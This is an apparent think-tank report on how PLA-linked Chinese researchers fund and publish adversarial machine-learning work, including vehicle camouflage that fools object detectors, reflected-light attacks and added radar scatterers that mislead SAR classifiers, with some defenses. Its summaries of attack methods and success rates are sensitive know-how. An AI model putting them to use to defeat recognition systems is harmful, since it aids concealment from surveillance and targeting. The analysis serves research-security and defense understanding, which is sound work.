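Several topics on the 2018 list concern robustness in the ordinary sense of coping with bad conditions. One is for cameras that recognize moving military targets at night, in fog and in rain. Another, a key project worth 2 million yuan to each of two teams, is for software that learns "robust features" from sensor data to predict faults in aircraft and engines. Fog and engine wear resemble random noise, which does far less damage than an attacker, so a team could meet either target with a model that is still highly vulnerable to adversarial examples.

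A topic that uses the Chinese word *duikang*, which can mean "adversarial", is not necessarily about adversarial machine learning. Topic 61403110304 uses it for drones that must decide quickly during combat, and the suggested method is game theory. Topic 61402080403 uses it for materials that keep equipment from showing up on new kinds of sensor. These materials have a purpose close to that of a physical adversarial attack, but they target the sensor itself, and the work is physics.

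The open calls therefore give little sign that the CMC asked universities for research on AI security under that name, but they are weak evidence about the restricted ones. If five of the 403 topics in the 173 Program's 2022 round had dealt with AI security, and the military had picked its 19 open topics at random, there would have been an almost 80% chance that all five were restricted. The chance would have been higher if the military had wanted to hide such work.

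### Reading a funding line

Most journals and conferences print the funding line in the acknowledgments or in a footnote on the first page. For example, a paper on making vehicle detectors resist printed patterns might have three authors, all at a civilian university, who thank the "Equipment Pre-research Field Fund under Grant 61403120104" and the National Natural Science Foundation of China.

The program's Chinese name is the best starting point for identifying the sponsor, because English names vary from paper to paper, sometimes within one laboratory. Here "equipment pre-research" points to the Equipment Development Department, while "field fund" alone could also have meant the 173 Program. If the authors have also published in Chinese under the same grant, that paper usually makes the program clear.

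The number that comes next leads back to the topic the team applied for, because under the department's rules a proposal fails if its number and title do not match an entry in the published list. In Northwest University's list, 61403120104 is intelligent perception in complex battlefield environments, with up to three projects of 500,000 yuan each. The goals were at least 20 video frames a second and more than 70% accuracy in detecting and recognizing targets, and the topic text does not mention an attacker.

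When the exact number is missing, neighboring numbers can help identify the topic. The six numbers from 61403110303 to 61403110308 all concern drones, and the three on the 2022 list that begin with 3151108 all concern computer security. Because a number identifies a topic rather than a team, three laboratories could each cite 61403120104 without having worked together, and an analyst would be wrong to treat their papers as the output of one project.

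The paper's first page gives each author's institution, but the English name may not show that an institution is military. The PLA Information Engineering University sounds civilian if an author omits "PLA". An author's biography or personal website may show past training at a PLA institution. All three authors in this example are civilians.

The reader then works out which grant supported which work. Some authors state which of them received each grant, or that one grant paid for the experiments. Where they only list the grants, the length of a grant can help. A 173 project lasts at most three years, so it probably contributed little to a paper submitted five years after it ended. Foreign grants need the same check, because audits of US-funded papers have found US defense funding in papers written with Chinese defense laboratories.

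The example paper is military-funded, because its funding line names a grant from a CMC department. But it would be wrong to say that the PLA commissioned research on adversarial attacks. The department asked for work on battlefield perception, and the team spent part of its time, possibly under the civilian grant, on making detectors harder to fool. The funding still matters because the department now has a contractor who understands the problem and may well use the method in what it delivers.

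Beijing Institute of Technology's research office collects its researchers' suggestions for SASTIND's calls and submits them before SASTIND writes the final text. If the CMC's departments also accept suggestions this way, some grant topics that seem to reflect military demand began as researchers' ideas.

The same steps apply to a paper with PLA authors and only civilian grants, like the earlier example on backdoors. Nanchang's guide lists national security among the purposes of both the National Key R&D Program and the Natural Science Foundation's major projects, but both are civilian, so a grant from either does not make such a paper military-funded.

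If the foundation's grant came from the NSAF fund, the paper would still have no PLA grant, but part of its money would come from a fund that a nuclear weapons laboratory helps to run. None of the three labels covers that case, so an analyst should report the fund by name. An analyst should also name a SASTIND grant, which is defense money but not the PLA's. Counting either grant as military funding would overstate the PLA's role, and counting it as civilian would hide a defense sponsor.

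### What funding lines leave out

Seven of the open topics on the 2022 list concern equipment for soldiers and command posts, such as eye-controlled displays, headsets for noisy battlefields, night vision and 3D maps. The winner of each must help test its product with the lead contractor of project 31511060401, which is not on the open list. A researcher who found papers from all seven teams would know the components and could guess how they fit together, but would have no public description of the project that joins them. AI research might be split up in the same way, with open papers on detection and a closed project on the weapon that uses it.

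Some grants may produce no papers, and so never appear in a funding line. The 2022 topics on processors and chips generally list papers among the expected results. The topic on protecting military software from tampering instead lists a prototype, source code and draft standards, and many of the 2018 topics list only research reports and patents. Teams working on these topics can publish but don't have to.

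Even when a paper exists, its grant number may not identify the project. A reader can look up 61403120104 only because a university left the 2018 list online. A restricted topic has no public entry, so its number shows at most the program, and a paper that credits the grant could come from a project on almost anything.

Authors can also leave a grant out. Some may have good reason to, since a military sponsor can put off foreign co-authors and draw scrutiny from governments that restrict research with China. Nobody can count these omissions from the papers, so a rise or fall in the number that acknowledge military funding may reflect what authors choose to disclose as well as what the PLA pays for.

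Local funding can also obscure a project's military connection. Tianjin's plan for 2018–2020, as summarized by CSET, includes a platform through which local companies could bid for PLA research contracts, under the guidance of the science ministry and the CMC's Science and Technology Commission. The city planned to support its military-civil fusion projects partly through its own industry fund, so a paper from one of those projects might credit only Tianjin.

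Other habits push up the count of military-funded papers. A team that has to account for a grant has an incentive to name it on every remotely related paper. SASTIND's projects at Beijing Institute of Technology end with a financial audit and tests against the agreed targets, so each extra paper helps when papers are among the promised results. If a laboratory holds one military and four civilian grants and thanks all five in ten papers, a database will record ten military-funded papers, even though the military grant may have paid for only one of them.

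## The Academy of Military Sciences: fooling cameras in the physical world

PLA employees also publish research on AI robustness under civilian grants. For example, a group whose regular authors include Wen Yao, Tingsong Jiang and Xiaoqian Chen works at the Defense Innovation Institute of the Academy of Military Sciences. Starting in 2021, the group published a series of papers in English on fooling models that interpret camera images, several of them about vehicle paintwork.

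The first author of most of these papers is Donghua Wang of Zhejiang University, a civilian university. The group's main vehicle paper lists only that affiliation for Wang. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), also lists Wang under the Defense Innovation Institute, and lists a co-author, Guijian Tang, under both the institute and the National University of Defense Technology. Wang therefore had a PLA affiliation that the vehicle paper doesn't show, though the survey doesn't specify whether Wang worked, studied or was only a visitor at the institute.

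### One pattern for every view

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture, names the object and gives a confidence score. The user sets a threshold, 0.5 in the academy group's experiments, and the software ignores anything that scores lower. To hide a truck, an attacker needs a paint scheme that pushes the truck's score below the threshold.

A pattern made for one photograph usually fails when the camera moves, because the new picture shows another part of the truck, or the same part at another angle. Researchers therefore look for the pattern that gives the painted truck the lowest average score from the detector over many viewing directions, distances and lighting conditions. This method is usually called "expectation over transformation".

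Suppose a detector gives an ordinary truck a score of 0.9 from the front, the back and both sides. Pattern A lowers the score to 0.05 from the front and changes nothing elsewhere, for an average of 0.69. Pattern B lowers it to 0.4 from every direction, which is low enough to hide the truck in all four views. Ranking the patterns by average score correctly puts B ahead of A. Pattern C scores 0.1 from three directions and 0.8 from the fourth. Its average of 0.275 is better than B's, but a drone circling the truck will detect it from the fourth direction.

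The group's own disguises also work less well from some angles. *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) sorted pictures of a disguised vehicle into eight sets by its heading. Detection fell below 20% of pictures in five sets but stayed at 47% in one. The 2022 survey mentions another team's remedy of optimizing for the hardest conditions instead of all of them.

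### What printing, light and cameras change

An adversarial pattern that works on a screen often works less well outdoors. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trace the loss to manufacturing the pattern and capturing it with a camera, two steps that a purely digital attack doesn't have. Printers can't match every color on a screen, and poor ones blur fine detail. Changing sunlight, rain or distance from the vehicle can then keep the camera from recording the pattern clearly.

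Tiny changes to each pixel, like those that defeated the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, would rarely survive both steps. Physical attackers therefore use large patterns that anyone can see. Wang, Liu and colleagues adjust the definition of an adversarial example to allow visible patterns in physical attacks, as long as people don't find them suspicious. Attackers then face a trade-off, because the patterns that fool a model best tend to look the strangest.

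The academy group has also tried reflected light in place of paint. In *RFLA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) report a success rate of about 99% against image classifiers when they added the light digitally. When they cast real light on a few printed pictures and photographed them from two meters away, the rate fell to 81% with sunlight and 88% with a flashlight, on 48 photographs for each. They acknowledge that the method would hardly work in fog or rain.

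### The academy's vehicle camouflage

Older methods stuck a patch on one part of a car, or covered only the doors, hood and roof, and they stopped working when the camera couldn't see the patterned area. In *FCA* ("full-coverage camouflage attack"), Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) covered the whole body except the windows, tires and lights. They computed the pattern against one detector, YOLO-V3, using its weights, then tested it on four other common detectors, all trained on a public set of everyday photographs.

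The main test used 3,000 pictures from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. For the physical test, the researchers printed the pattern on a color office printer, stuck the pieces on a toy car and photographed it 144 times with a phone, from eight directions, at three distances and against different backgrounds. They write that limited funds and conditions kept them from painting a real car. The table gives the share of pictures in which each detector still found the car.

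| Detector | Simulator, ordinary car | Simulator, camouflaged | Toy car, ordinary | Toy car, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-V5 | 92% | 32% | 100% | 65% |
| Faster R-CNN | 86% | 34% | 89% | 24% |
| SSD | 82% | 29% | 78% | 29% |
| Mask R-CNN | 89% | 31% | 97% | 29% |

The camouflage lowered detection by about 56 percentage points on average in the simulator and 54 on the toy car. It worked on detectors that the researchers had not used to compute it, which matters because an army rarely knows its opponent's model. On the toy car, it was much weaker against YOLO-V5, which still detected the car in two-thirds of the photographs. In rendered pictures where something hid part of the car, the attack's success against YOLO-V5 dropped to between 62% and 79% at the longer distances.

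Even with the better figures, the camouflage would not hide a vehicle from a video camera. If a detector finds the car in 29% of pictures, its chance of finding it at least once in ten independent pictures is 1 − 0.71^10, or about 97%. Neighboring video frames look alike, so the true figure is lower, but a drone circling for a minute collects many different views. The camouflage might still delay detection, or cause software that requires several detections in a row to discard the car as noise.

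*FCA* has eight authors, seven of whom give the academy's institute as their affiliation. Three of those seven have email addresses at the National University of Defense Technology. The paper lists three grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and one from Hunan Province for postgraduate research. Most of its authors are therefore military staff, but it lists no military grant. *RFLA* lists only two of the same three foundation grants. The PLA presumably paid most of the authors' salaries, but it evidently did not provide a full-size car for *FCA*.

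For the 2024 paper, the group assumed that an attacker can feed images to a detector and see the results but not the weights. The researchers covered a digital vehicle with pictures so that it looked like a van with graffiti, which people in a city would ignore. The best version lowered detection by 74 points on average in the software used to find the arrangement of pictures, and by 31 points in a more realistic simulator.

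The pictures in that version were patches that other researchers had designed to fool detectors, so they weren't innocent graffiti. With ordinary pictures of animals, which would attract less suspicion, the drop in the realistic simulator was about 11 points. The group tested neither version on a physical object and counted the simulation as the physical test.

The researchers also tried the method on a digital model of a warplane, the most openly military object in these papers. The specially designed patches lowered detection by 90 points in the realistic simulator, while the animal pictures had almost no effect. The stated reason for choosing a car in the 2021 paper was everyday traffic surveillance.

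The 2024 paper also retests the group's own 2021 camouflage. In the realistic simulator, the camouflage lowered detection by an average of 22 points, compared with 56 in the original study. Three of the four detectors were of the same kinds as before, so much of the difference probably comes from the new scenes. A success rate from one simulator is therefore weak evidence of how the same pattern would perform in another, let alone in the physical world.

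### Camouflage from two army universities

The strongest pattern in that comparison, which lowered detection by 59 points, came from a method that Yexin Duan and others published in 2022. Duan teaches at the Army Military Transportation University and has a doctorate from the Army Engineering University. Wang and colleagues suggest that Duan's pattern did better because its designers had access to the weights of the detectors they attacked and used more data.

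In *Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflages for Image Classifiers* (2024, in Chinese), Duan, He and colleagues target classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, rather than detectors. Six of the eight authors work at the two army universities, and the paper lists only one grant, from the National Natural Science Foundation. Like the academy group, they cover the whole vehicle and average over viewpoints and lighting. But they want the classifier to give a jeep a specific wrong label, "tractor" or "traffic light", and they count any other mistake as a failure.

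The researchers built a virtual city and took 240 pictures of each version of the jeep, half in bright light and half in dim light. One classifier that they had not used to compute the pattern classified the jeep as a tractor in 72% of the bright pictures but only 16% of the dim ones. For another, the figures were 87% and 77%. They found that nearly all the tractor photographs in the classifiers' training data were taken in good light, which may explain the difference. Making a jeep pass for a traffic light was much harder, with success rates of 6% and 7% on the first classifier. The researchers think the jeep's wheels made it easier to pass off as a tractor but harder to pass off as a traffic light.

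Duan and colleagues also tested the attack on a commercial image-recognition service from Clarifai, whose model they could not inspect. The service labeled 42 of 100 camouflaged pictures, all simulated, as a tractor. They then 3D-printed a camouflaged jeep, put it on a turntable and filmed it with a phone. A classifier labeled it a tractor in 66% of 2,126 video frames, and the attack again worked better in bright light. But that classifier was one of the four they had used to compute the pattern, so neither test combined a real object with an unknown model.

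A 3D-printed model is a better stand-in for a painted vehicle than pieces of paper on a toy. But the task is simpler, because a classifier is given a picture of the jeep and only has to name it, while a detector must first find the jeep in the scene. An army could want either effect, since a vehicle that a detector misses gets no attention, and one that it finds but labels a tractor may be ignored by a commander looking for tanks.

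### The survey with Beihang

The academy group had used other Chinese researchers' work from the beginning. For their 2021 camouflage, Donghua Wang and colleagues took simulator pictures from Jiakai Wang, Aishan Liu, Xianglong Liu and others, who had made an earlier camouflage, and used that camouflage as a main point of comparison. In 2023 those three wrote the survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* with Donghua Wang, the academy's Tingsong Jiang and others, including a researcher at the University of Macau. Jiakai Wang, the first author, was by then at Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing, and the two Lius were at Beihang, one of the Seven Sons.

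The 2023 survey covers more than 100 studies. Most of it concerns attacks, which it classifies by how the attacker makes the pattern and how the camera captures it. It also lists qualities of a good physical attack. The pattern should fool the model without alarming people, be easy to make, and keep working in bad conditions. Ideally, it should also work on models and objects other than those used to design it.

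The survey covers defenses in one part, together with open problems and future opportunities, after two longer parts on the nature and types of attack. It aims to help protect real applications, and its account of why attacks fail may be at least as useful for that as a list of defenses. If distance, angle, light and camera quality all weaken a pattern, a defender can make the attacker's job harder by photographing an object from several directions or with different sensors. *RFLA* similarly recommends systems that combine more than one kind of input as a defense against its own attack, though it does not test one.

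### Do attack papers serve defense?

Together, the 2024 paper and the earlier work it cites by the same researchers include seven attack methods and one survey of attacks. One method, developed in work led by Guijian Tang, imitates weather to fool detectors that work on aerial images, a setting closer to military reconnaissance than a street is. The list probably understates the group's defensive work, since a paper about attacks mostly cites other papers about attacks. Still, none of the four attack papers described above, including the one from the army universities, tests a defense.

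The 2022 survey justifies this imbalance by arguing that making deployed systems more robust is urgent and first requires a thorough study of physical attacks. It also expresses the hope of helping others in "developing stronger physical adversarial attacks". It covers 95 papers published up to July 2023, about twice as many as each of two competing surveys. Duan and colleagues likewise say that their results will help make recognition systems more secure, and add that camouflage can protect people's privacy from such systems.

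The argument is partly right, because robustness tests and adversarial training both depend on attacks. A developer could photograph vehicles with the academy's patterns on them and train a detector on the pictures. The simulator that the group built in 2024 to compare attacks on equal terms could also compare detectors. That would partly address the PLA's lack of standard ways to test its AI, which Chinese defense experts have complained about.

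But the group stopped before that stage. In the 2021 study, Wang and colleagues tried to improve their camouflage using the pictures in which it had failed, but this hardly helped. They could just as easily have retrained the detectors on the pictures in which the camouflage succeeded, which would have shown whether this simple defense works. They ended the paper by hoping that their method would offer a new direction for physical attacks.

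The results are also a poor guide for choosing a detector. On the toy car, the 2021 camouflage affected YOLO-V5 the least and Mask R-CNN the most. When the group ran many attacks in the 2024 simulator, a version of YOLO-V5 was the most vulnerable, finding the vehicle in 39% of pictures on average, while Mask R-CNN found it in 84%. The patterns, the scenes and the detectors' accuracy on ordinary vehicles all differed between the two tests, and any of these differences could have reversed the order.

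In military use, the words "attack" and "defense" can also swap meanings. Machine-learning researchers call a pattern that fools a detector an attack, but a crew that paints it on a truck is defending itself against bombing. The same paint would count as counter-AI warfare. The academy's researchers mostly write about self-driving cars and surveillance. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) also has a civilian subject, but it mentions military use directly, saying that attacks on vehicle detectors have "a huge impact on military applications".

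Publishing a pattern makes it less useful as a weapon, since an opponent can train its detectors to recognize it. Wang and colleagues announced that they would also release the code for the 2021 camouflage, which an army would be unlikely to do if it had the pattern ready for its own vehicles. The open papers are therefore better evidence that the academy has people who know how to make such patterns than that the PLA uses them. Even after a pattern is out of date, the same people could test Chinese detectors or design a new camouflage in secret.

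The method has stayed relevant longer than the pattern. *R-PGA* (March 2026), a paper on vehicle camouflage, still cites the academy's 2021 work alongside methods published in 2024 and 2025. Any laboratory that builds detectors for drones, including one that works for the PLA's opponents, can use the same literature.

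## The National University of Defense Technology: radar recognition and model security

Cameras work poorly at night or through cloud and smoke, so armies also look for vehicles with radar and use AI to interpret the images. At the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university in Changsha, a team that includes Bowen Peng, Bo Peng and Li Liu studies how an opponent could fool that AI. The team's main paper, from 2022, also tests a defense against such attacks, unlike the academy's camouflage papers. Other researchers at the university publish on drone swarms and language models.

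### A PLA university in civilian programs

The university began in 1953 as the PLA's Military Academy of Engineering in Harbin. It moved to Changsha in 1970, took its present name in 1978, and merged in 2017 with several other institutions, including a defense information institute and a communications institute in Xi'an. Like the academy, it answers to the CMC. In a 2023 letter for its 70th anniversary, Xi praised its progress in developing weapons and asked it to train "high-caliber professional military personnel", according to *Xi hails National University of Defense Technology over 70 yrs* (2023), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

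NUDT describes itself differently to English and Chinese readers. Its English website describes it as a "comprehensive research university" with more than 4,000 faculty and includes the PLA in a list of historical milestones. A Chinese post on its site, *岁月如歌(40)| 《烽火》相传·砺剑新程* (2025), presents a song for graduates leaving for their units, who vow to go from the university to the battlefield. The post also mentions that Xi gave the newly merged university a military flag in July 2017.

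NUDT nevertheless belongs to the same state programs as China's leading civilian universities, including Project 211, Project 985 and the current "Double First-Class" program. Its 2018 progress report to that last program, *“双一流”建设 2018 年度进展报告* (2019), lists the training of military personnel first among its achievements, followed by both national and army teaching prizes.

The university's researchers also publish in international journals. The 2022 radar paper appeared in a journal of the IEEE, an international engineering society based in the United States. The IEEE has an agreement with a consortium of Chinese academic libraries that makes open-access publishing easier for their authors. It describes this agreement on a page about the university, *National University of Defense Technology*, which begins with the PLA academy of 1953, so the military connection is public.

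### Why pixel changes fail against radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes pictures from radio echoes. A plane or satellite sends out microwave pulses as it flies and records the echoes at successive positions. A computer combines them into a picture much sharper than the same antenna could make standing still. One company had 48 radar satellites in June 2025, according to *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a study from Adelaide University.

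Radar images are hard for people to read, so an army that collects many of them needs software to find and identify targets. Lemeire and colleagues point out that this dependence makes the software worth attacking. It also means that an attacker has less need to avoid looking suspicious, which is the main constraint on camouflage paint meant to fool cameras.

Many researchers first attacked radar classifiers by making tiny changes to many pixels, using methods developed for photographs. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) argue that nobody could produce most of those changes with real objects. In a photograph, a small spot on a truck's roof supplies the light for roughly one pixel, and a painter can change that spot without changing the next one. Radar software calculates every pixel from all the echoes together, and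 each object on the ground affects several pixels.

The team's data settings show why. A radar's resolution along its line of sight is the speed of light divided by twice its bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 0.59 gigahertz, that is 3 × 10⁸ / (2 × 0.59 × 10⁹), or about 0.25 meters. In the other direction the limit is about 0.31 meters. But each pixel covers only about 0.17 by 0.20 meters, because the software stretches 85 × 85 measurements into a picture of 128 × 128 pixels. Even a tiny object therefore blurs across neighboring pixels, with fainter streaks farther out. Real objects can hardly produce a computed pattern that brightens one pixel and darkens the next.

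An attacker could still change the pixels by breaking into the computer that holds the picture, but somebody with that access has simpler ways to do damage. The changes are also fragile. DeepFool, a well-known pixel attack, fooled the team's classifiers on 96% of pictures, but on 4% after a median filter, a routine step that replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood.

### Adding objects to the scene

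Peng and colleagues limit the attacker to adding objects. They use a model from 1999 that treats the echo from a vehicle as the sum of the echoes from simple reflecting shapes, called scatterers. Seven numbers describe each scatterer: its strength, its two coordinates, its length, its orientation, and how its echo changes with the radio frequency and with the viewing angle.

The coordinates matter because a more distant object returns a later echo, and the software uses that delay to place the bright spot. Length and orientation matter because a long flat surface returns a strong echo only when it faces the radar. The number for frequency takes one of five values and helps to identify the shape. For example, it is 1 for a corner made of flat plates and 0 for a sphere.

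The team calculates the radar image these numbers would produce and searches for values that make a classifier mislabel it. An attacker using three scatterers has only 21 numbers to choose, compared with the 7,744 pixels of an 88 × 88 image, so it was not obvious that the attack would succeed.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on MSTAR, a public set of radar images that two U.S. military research bodies funded. MSTAR shows ten ground vehicles, nine of them Soviet designs such as the T-72 tank. The team trained eight standard neural networks on these images, and the networks labeled 96% to 98% of ordinary test images correctly. The team then took 1,000 images that all eight had labeled correctly. Adding one scatterer changed the label in 54% of them on average, adding two in 77%, and adding three in 87%.

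These rates apply when the attacker knows the network's weights and can choose new scatterers for every picture. In a more realistic test, the team computed three scatterers against one network and tried them on another, where they worked in only 26% of cases on average.

The scatterers also survived routine processing fairly well. After the median filter, the rate for a single scatterer fell from 54% to 40%. But the rate for an earlier pixel attack by the same team, which alters the grainy noise of radar images, fell only from 80% to 69%. The case for the scatterers therefore rests on the claim that somebody could build them, rather than on their resistance to filtering.

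### Training a classifier against added objects

Peng and colleagues say their main aim is defense. They retrained one of the eight networks, AConvNet, with scatterers added to every training picture. For comparison, they trained a second copy against PGD, a standard attack that slightly changes every pixel. The table gives the share of pictures each version labeled correctly.

| Test | Ordinary training | Trained against scatterers | Trained against pixel changes |
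|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| Pixel changes (PGD) | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Training against scatterers raised accuracy under that attack by about 41 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one point. With three scatterers, the undefended network did slightly worse than random guessing among ten vehicles, while the defended one was right nearly half the time. That is a large improvement, but still a poor basis for choosing targets. When three scatterers fooled the defended network, its average confidence in the wrong label was still 81%, down from 91% without the defense, so an operator could not rely on low confidence as a warning.

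Each kind of training helped against its own attack but hardly at all against the other. Training against scatterers cut accuracy under pixel changes from 42% to 13%. This matters for comparing laboratories because many researchers measure robustness only by accuracy under PGD. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on running robust radar classifiers efficiently, defines robustness this way and calls the measure widely used. By this measure, the network trained against scatterers is the least robust of the three, although it resists objects on the ground far better than the other two. A military buyer who asked only for "adversarial robustness" could receive a classifier that three well-placed pieces of metal fool nine times in ten.

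The best-defended result, 46%, is an upper limit because it comes from one attack with a limited number of attempts, and a more thorough search could find scatterers that this one missed. To save time, the team trained the network against a version of the attack that needed much less computation than the one used in the tests. The method doesn't prove that a given number of scatterers of a given strength can't change a label. That would require formal verification, a family of techniques that tries to prove such limits mathematically and is difficult to apply to large networks.

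Computing power is another constraint, particularly on a drone or satellite. According to *ARMOR*, adversarial training often requires larger networks to keep both accuracy and robustness, and larger networks need more computing to label each picture. In the 2022 tests, a single scatterer fooled the three smallest networks in 59% to 60% of pictures, compared with 54% across all eight. Peng and colleagues recommend small networks for equipment with limited computing power, though they trained only the smallest of them to resist attack.

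### From simulation to a real radar

Using metal objects to mislead radar is much older than AI. Lemeire and colleagues call it passive jamming because the objects reflect the radar's signal rather than emitting their own. The usual tool is the corner reflector, three metal plates joined at right angles, which returns a strong echo. A conventional decoy makes a vehicle or ship appear on radar where there is none, whereas the NUDT method would leave a real tank visible and try to make the software classify it as a truck.

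The team simulated the reflectors on a computer instead of building them, and named real-world tests as future work. In 2025 Lemeire and colleagues reported that nobody had published a validated test with a real radar in flight, and that all evaluations of such attacks were still simulations. A PLA unit that had carried out a flight test would probably keep it secret, so the lack of published tests is stronger evidence about the published methods than about what the PLA has tested.

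The 2022 method, like others of its kind, assumes that the attacker knows the radar's viewing angle. Crews on the ground may know when a satellite will pass, but they can't count on knowing a drone's path. Lemeire and colleagues designed a simulated attack that works without knowing the angle, and its four reflectors fooled AConvNet in 69% of cases. The NUDT team's three scatterers had fooled the same network in 92% of pictures, with the angle known. The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but uncertainty about the angle evidently makes the attacker's job harder. Pictures from several directions should therefore help a defender, as they might against camouflage paint.

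The simulation also simplifies the physics. In *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, Ruan, Cui and Mao (2024) object that attacks based on scattering models apply the model to a finished image instead of building it into the imaging process, and they call such attacks "pseudo-physical". In the NUDT paper, for example, Peng and colleagues add the brightness of the scatterers to the brightness of the original image, and justify this by saying that radar imaging is linear. It is linear for the waves, which can reinforce or cancel each other, but not for their brightness. Two echoes of strength 1 that reach the same pixel can combine to anything from 0 to 2, but adding their brightness always gives 2. The real image could therefore look quite different from the simulated one where a scatterer's echo overlaps the vehicle's.

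Ye, Kannan, Prasanna and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, and also argued that an attacker has to add objects rather than edit pixels. Their "adversary" is the side that wants to hide a target on the ground, as with camouflage paint.

The NUDT experiment tested its networks on pictures much like the ones used to train them. Both sets show the same individual vehicle of each type, from 17 degrees above the horizon in training and 15 degrees in testing. The networks' 98% accuracy therefore partly reflects how well they memorized ten particular vehicles. The MSTAR collection also has harder tests, with steeper angles and different versions of a vehicle, but the team left them out because it wanted to study confusion between types.

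In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) at Fudan, a civilian university in Shanghai, report that networks may rely more on the background of a radar picture than on the vehicle. Changes to the vehicle then have little effect, so the network seems robust. They call this "negative robustness" because the same network would probably fail if the vehicle stood on different ground. Peng and colleagues checked which parts of the picture their defended network attended to. In the examples they show, these parts stayed the same after the attack, while the undefended network's attention shifted. A few examples can't rule out the Fudan group's concern for other pictures.

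This research is published openly, but the openness may not extend to Chinese radar data. Lemeire and colleagues note that radar images are expensive to collect and that many operational datasets are confidential. A PLA university may well have access to such datasets from China. By publishing results on the American MSTAR dataset, it can compare its methods with those of foreign laboratories without revealing how well Chinese radars perform or which vehicles Chinese software can recognize.

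The team has continued to work on the subject. Ruan and colleagues cite seven other papers by its members from 2022 to 2024, six of them with titles about attacks or vulnerability. One from 2024 considers how an attacker with only simulated radar images could fool a classifier trained on real ones. This is a realistic situation for any military, since an opponent will not share its training data. The main paper is the only one of the eight with "defense" in its title, though titles are a rough guide to content.

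Resistance to deliberate interference has become a normal requirement for radar target recognition. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, lists adversarial examples and electronic jamming among the things a good system must withstand, along with noise, partly hidden targets and vehicles in unusual positions. Radar engineers already had reasons to care about the other problems. The same team can therefore work on both accuracy and security, and a grant for better radar recognition may pay for both.

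### Who paid for the radar work

The 2022 paper has five authors, all of whom list NUDT, a military university, as their affiliation. It acknowledges four grants, all from civilian sources. One is from the science ministry's National Key R&D Program, two are from the National Natural Science Foundation, and one is from a Changsha city program for outstanding young researchers.

The same is true of three other PLA papers on fooling recognition systems, two from the Academy of Military Sciences and one mainly from two army universities. The four papers are grouped here as examples because they study the same kind of attack and have PLA authors, but they are not a representative sample.

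| Paper | PLA institution | National civilian grants | Local civilian grants | Military grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FCA* (2021), vehicle camouflage | Academy of Military Sciences | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| *RFLA* (2023), reflected light | Academy of Military Sciences | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflages* (2024), jeep camouflage | Two army universities | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Peng and colleagues, radar scatterers | NUDT | 3 | 1 | 0 |

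Four papers are too few to show how common this pattern is. If a third of all such papers named a military grant, the chance of finding none among four chosen at random would be (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. The actual uncertainty is larger, because the two academy papers come from the same group and share grants.

The lack of a military grant is also weaker evidence about the work's purpose at a PLA university than it would be elsewhere. The academy's researchers write mostly about self-driving cars, whereas Peng and colleagues' work is openly military. They refer to the "high-stakes nature of military and homeland security applications" and illustrate their method with a T-62 tank. The civilian funders presumably knew they were supporting a military university.

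The research may not have needed an additional grant from a military sponsor. The university presumably pays the researchers, and it may also have bought the eight-GPU Nvidia server they used for their experiments. The funding line would look the same whether the researchers chose the topic themselves or a superior assigned it as part of their ordinary duties.

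## Beihang University: from image robustness to language models

Beihang University in Beijing is one of the Seven Sons and, unlike the Academy of Military Sciences and NUDT, does not belong to the PLA. Joske estimates that most of its research spending goes to defense. It ranks in the world's top ten for several critical technologies, including drones, according to ASPI's *The 2025 expansion*, a video about the think tank's updated tracker.

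Two groups at Beihang work on AI robustness. Xianglong Liu and Aishan Liu are the senior figures in the larger one, which started with attacks on image recognition and now also studies language models. Xingxing Wei leads the other. Wei earned a bachelor's degree at Beihang, worked as an engineer at Alibaba and did postdoctoral research at Tsinghua before returning in 2019.

### Patches and camouflage

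An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that covers only part of a scene, such as a sticker on a box. In 2019, Xianglong Liu's group published a way to generate such patches. In 2020, it designed one to fool automatic checkouts, where a camera identifies the goods a shopper is buying. The patch was "universal", meaning a single pattern should work on many products.

The group turned to vehicles in 2021 with *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, in which Jiakai Wang, then a doctoral student, worked with Aishan Liu, Xianglong Liu and others on two faults of earlier camouflage patterns. The patterns often failed against models that their designers hadn't attacked, and they looked suspicious to people. To address the first fault, the team used a model's attention, meaning the parts of a picture that contribute most to its answer. Different models tend to attend to similar parts of a vehicle,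 so a pattern that draws one model's attention away from the car should work on others too. To make the pattern less noticeable to people, the team tried to make it look like something that belongs in the scene.

They tested the camouflage on a toy car, and the academy's group did the same with its own later that year. Both teams needed the weights of the model they attacked. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, a survey by Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), classes Beihang's pattern as "meaningful", because a person can see a picture in it, and the academy's as "meaningless".

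The version of the camouflage paper the team posted in March 2021 lists no grants, so on that evidence the paper is only military-linked. This doesn't show that the funding was civilian, since authors often add acknowledgments only to the final conference version.

The group has also worked on defenses. In *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World* (2022), Jiakai Wang, Yin and colleagues designed patches that help a model recognize an object. In 2024 Wang and others published NAPGuard, a method for detecting adversarial patches that look natural, as the 2021 camouflage was meant to. Attacks still dominate the group's work. Judging by their titles, ten of the 14 selected publications on Wang's personal website are about attacks and two are about defenses, while the others cover physical adversarial examples in general.

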